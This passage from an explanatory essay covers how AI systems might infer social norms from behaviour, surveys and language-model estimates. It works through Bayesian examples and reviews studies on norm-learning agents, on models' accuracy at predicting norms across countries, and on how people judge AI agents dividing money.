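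Now she learns that few other people share or think one should. The unconditional hypothesis still predicts 0.8, but the conditional one predicts 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities of what it sees. If she shares three times and the choices are independent, that ratio is 0.8³ to 0.3³, or 0.512 to 0.027. Starting from even odds, the probability of an unconditional motive is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or 95%. The other possible results are also informative:

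| Times she shares out of three | Probability if unconditional | Probability if conditional | Updated probability that she is unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.027 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.189 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.441 | 18% |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.343 | 2% |

The 95% figure assumes that she believes the message. If there is a 20% chance that she would ignore it, a conditional sharer might carry on as before, and the probability of three acts of sharing under that hypothesis rises to (0.2 × 0.512) + (0.8 × 0.027), or 0.124. The probability that her sharing is unconditional then falls from 95% to 80%. Watching her for longer hardly helps, because that probability can never rise above 83% while this doubt remains. Asking her what she now expects of others would be more informative than a hundred further observations.

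The choices also have to be independent. If she decides once and repeats the decision out of habit, her three choices are only as much evidence as one, and the probability is 73%.

Most people will provide only one choice, not three, so a learner may only be able to estimate how many people in the population fit each hypothesis. If sharing falls from 80% to 55% among people who receive the message, and everyone fits one of the two hypotheses, then half of the population must be unconditional (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55), but the learner would not know which people are in that half.

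An unconditional motive can still be either a taste or a principle, so the learner also needs to ask about her own view.

### Inferring norms from what many people do

Some models are designed to infer norms without asking anyone. They assume that a norm constrains everyone in a setting, whereas desires vary from person to person, so behaviour that many people share is evidence of a norm.

Suppose a visitor to a cafeteria thinks there is a 50% chance of a norm of returning trays. With a norm, 90% of people always return their trays, and without one, only the 30% who like tidiness do. If the visitor sees one person return a tray, the probability of a norm rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Seeing the same person do it twice more doesn't change this, because a tidy person would do that even without a norm. But if the visitor sees three different people return their trays, the probability rises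 to 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³), or 96%.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people reason in a similar way. They told 200 Americans about Bailey, who leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who sees this and can ask Bailey to return it. A second story was about littering. Participants thought a norm was less likely once they knew Bailey had left the tray, but more likely again if Casey objected.

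Tan and Ong calibrated several Bayesian models with some participants' estimates of the separate probabilities, then compared the models' conclusions with those of other participants. The average correlation with people's judgements across the two stories was 0.94 for a model in which norms affect both desires and actions, and 0.93 for one in which norms affect only actions.

Participants' direct answers distinguish these models better. They thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if there was a norm of doing so, which means they did not treat norms and desires as independent. If they are right, a learner cannot find a person's desires by subtracting the norm's effect from her behaviour, because the norm helped form those desires.

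Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built software agents that infer norms and then follow them. The agents collect apples in a simulated world where a river becomes polluted unless someone cleans it. Each agent has its own rewards but assumes that everyone follows the same rules. When other agents pass up apples that they would be expected to want, it becomes more confident that a rule forbids taking them. With a single possible rule, an agent values a move at

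*own reward − (probability that the rule exists × cost of breaking it)*.

If an apple is worth 1 point and breaking the rule loses the agent 3, the agent leaves the apple once it is more than one-third sure of the rule.

In one experiment, a newcomer considered 68 possible rules while watching three experienced agents that followed five of them. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas some methods that learn norms from punishment by trial and error take millions. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were among the five. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones. Others described things that never happened, such as moving about when the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept pollution from getting that high.

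This error is likely whenever people share a reason to act alike. If the cafeteria's tray station is beside the exit, 90% of people may return their trays even without a norm. Seeing three people return their trays is then no evidence of a norm, but a learner that still assumes only 30% would do so without one will assign a 96% probability to the norm. In the same way, it could mistake a taste that everyone has for an obligation. Asking people whether they would disapprove of someone who left a tray would correct the error.

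The newcomer also missed a real rule, that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. It gave this rule an average probability of only 0.4, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. A learner that infers rules from how often people comply will underestimate obligations that people accept but find hard to meet.

Under pluralistic ignorance, where everyone follows a rule that most people privately reject, this kind of learner will correctly infer the rule but learn nothing about the rejection. Such learners could also help create norms. When Oldenburg and Tan started three agents with no rules, the agents eventually agreed on some by watching and copying one another, and many of these served no purpose. AI assistants that treat each other's behaviour as evidence of what people expect could do the same.

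### Using language models to estimate norms

Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could supply a learner's initial beliefs about norms, which would be much cheaper than a survey. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such estimates are for the United States. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. A sample of 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked language models to predict the average ratings.

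GPT-4.5's predictions were off by 0.68 points on average and were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models beat at least 96% of participants.

The comparison favours the models, because only their answers were meant to predict the average. A participant who knows that most Americans object to swearing on a bus, but does not mind it herself, counts as inaccurate if she gives her own view. Strimling and colleagues argue that people giving such ratings are largely reporting a shared standard. That may be true of many everyday manners, but it is least likely for disputed norms, where a learner most needs help. A fairer test would pay people to predict the average too.

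The models also tended to make the same mistakes. For reading in church, participants gave an average of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73, perhaps because its prediction did not account for the hymn books people had in mind. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro erred in the same direction, so averaging several models' predictions would not remove the error.

The results are much worse for differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey ratings did, so a model would typically put two societies that are one point apart in the survey less than half a point apart.

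The models were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. For each scenario, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. Correlations were higher for kissing and flirting, and close to zero for ordinary behaviour such as talking. Asking in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. However, none of the four models, whether asked in English or Arabic, reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

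When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. An assistant that doesn't know where its user lives may therefore apply a model's estimates of American manners. The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. Newer models may do better, although the three that the researchers tested after GPT-5 did not reproduce more of the variation.

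For now, developers can use a model's estimate as a first guess and correct it with a small survey of the relevant group. Suppose a model estimates an action's appropriateness at 0.6, and past errors suggest a standard error of 0.4. A survey of the user's community gives 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared standard error gives the survey 16 times as much weight as the model, and the combined estimate is 0.13.

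To detect pluralistic ignorance, the survey should also ask people what they think others believe. Neither study tested whether models can predict those answers separately from people's own ratings.

### When the AI system is the one acting

An assistant that divides money or negotiates for its user also needs to know which norms apply to it. In the dictator-game experiment described earlier, people judged most divisions more harshly when a language model made them.

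In a second experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou again used coordination-game elicitation, asking 1,505 Americans to rate how appropriate it is to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Raters considered it 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if it came from a language model than if it came from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a model being too generous with the money of the person it represents. For offers below half, ratings did not differ significantly between models and people.

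Raters did not clearly object to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf. They rated rejecting an offer of nothing 0.11 lower when a model did it. This difference was not significant after correction for eleven comparisons, though raters may still have been slightly reluctant to have a model do this.

These ratings cover one-off games in two rich countries, and they measure what people consider appropriate rather than what they would want from their own assistant. Still, they give developers a reason to collect a second set of ratings with the AI system as the actor. An assistant that copies how its user divides money could offend the recipient by giving too little or fail its user by giving too much.

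### From question to estimate

A developer could combine these designs as follows, here for the assistant that drafts evening emails:

1. List the actions open to the employee, such as replying tonight or waiting until morning. Find out whose opinion matters to her, since it may be her manager's and not her colleagues'.
2. Ask a language model how that group would rate each action, and correct its estimates with a small survey. If the assistant will send replies itself, ask about that too.
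3. Ask employees for their own ratings. Then pay them for guessing how others answered and how many people reply in the evening. Do this some weeks before recording the choices.
4. Check how often employees' own ratings differ from what they think others believe. If they almost never do, report one combined weight and do not try to divide it.
5. Vary expectations. Use vignettes widely and staggered corrections among people who have consented, and record any natural changes in visibility.
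6. Measure expectations again, and keep everyone in the comparison, including people who did not believe the message.
7. Estimate separate weights for practical costs, the employee's own rating and the rating she expects from others. Add a term for how many people she expects to reply. Where two explanations fit equally well, store a probability for each.
8. Test the estimates on new choices under different conditions, such as after reply times become invisible. A learner that has only copied past behaviour will predict no change.

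Steps 1 to 4 require only questions and may be enough for many products. The later steps are worth the trouble when a wrong guess about motives would lead the assistant to do something its user would regret.

### Discount the norm or keep it?

Even when a learner separates the motives correctly, its developers must still decide what it should do with the norm's influence, and they often overlook this decision. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

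One option is for the learner to treat the norm as pressure and discount it. Employees who answer emails at night only because they fear disapproval may welcome an assistant that helps them stop. Tan and colleagues point out that many social norms are oppressive and shape preferences in ways that seem to go against people's interests. A learner that serves those preferences may also strengthen the norm. If the assistant makes evening replies easier, employees will see more of them and feel more obliged to send their own.

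The case for keeping the norm is that people may value conforming. Someone who wears black to a funeral may have no private taste for black, but an adviser who ignored the custom would serve her badly. Tan and colleagues distinguish norms that people follow for convenience from social influences that are part of what people care about, such as a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's wish to uphold equality. Removing the second kind would remove some of the person's real preferences.

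A learner could also keep a person's wish to conform but correct her beliefs about what others think. Suppose an employee rates replying tonight at −0.4 compared with waiting until morning, thinks her colleagues would rate it at 0.6, and gives both ratings a weight of 1. This table leaves out practical costs and shows the total under each approach. A positive number means that she should reply tonight:

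| Treatment of the norm | Colleagues' real rating is −0.6 | Colleagues' real rating is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as she perceives it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct it, then keep it | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Discount it | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If she is mistaken about her colleagues, correcting the norm and discounting it lead to the same advice. The advice differs only when the norm is real and she disagrees with it. Correcting the norm is still risky in practice, because colleagues who privately dislike evening emails may complain about a late reply if each of them thinks the others support the rule. The assistant should tell her what her colleagues really think and let her decide, rather than silently stop sending replies.

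Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They would align each system with standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. Ratings of appropriateness would then be useful evidence about the target. They argue that much human feedback already consists of such ratings, because raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they personally enjoy. Even if most users said they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, this would not settle whether it should write them.

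People might drop a norm they follow today if they negotiated it openly, especially if most of them privately reject it. Ratings can therefore inform the discussion that Tan and colleagues propose, but cannot replace it.

The hardest cases are norms that have sincere support but harm people with little say. If most fathers in a village sincerely approve of child marriage, correcting their beliefs about each other will not weaken the norm, and a majority vote among them would confirm it. Tan and colleagues suggest that for judgements of harm, developers might choose raters from among those most directly affected, which in this village would mean asking the daughters.
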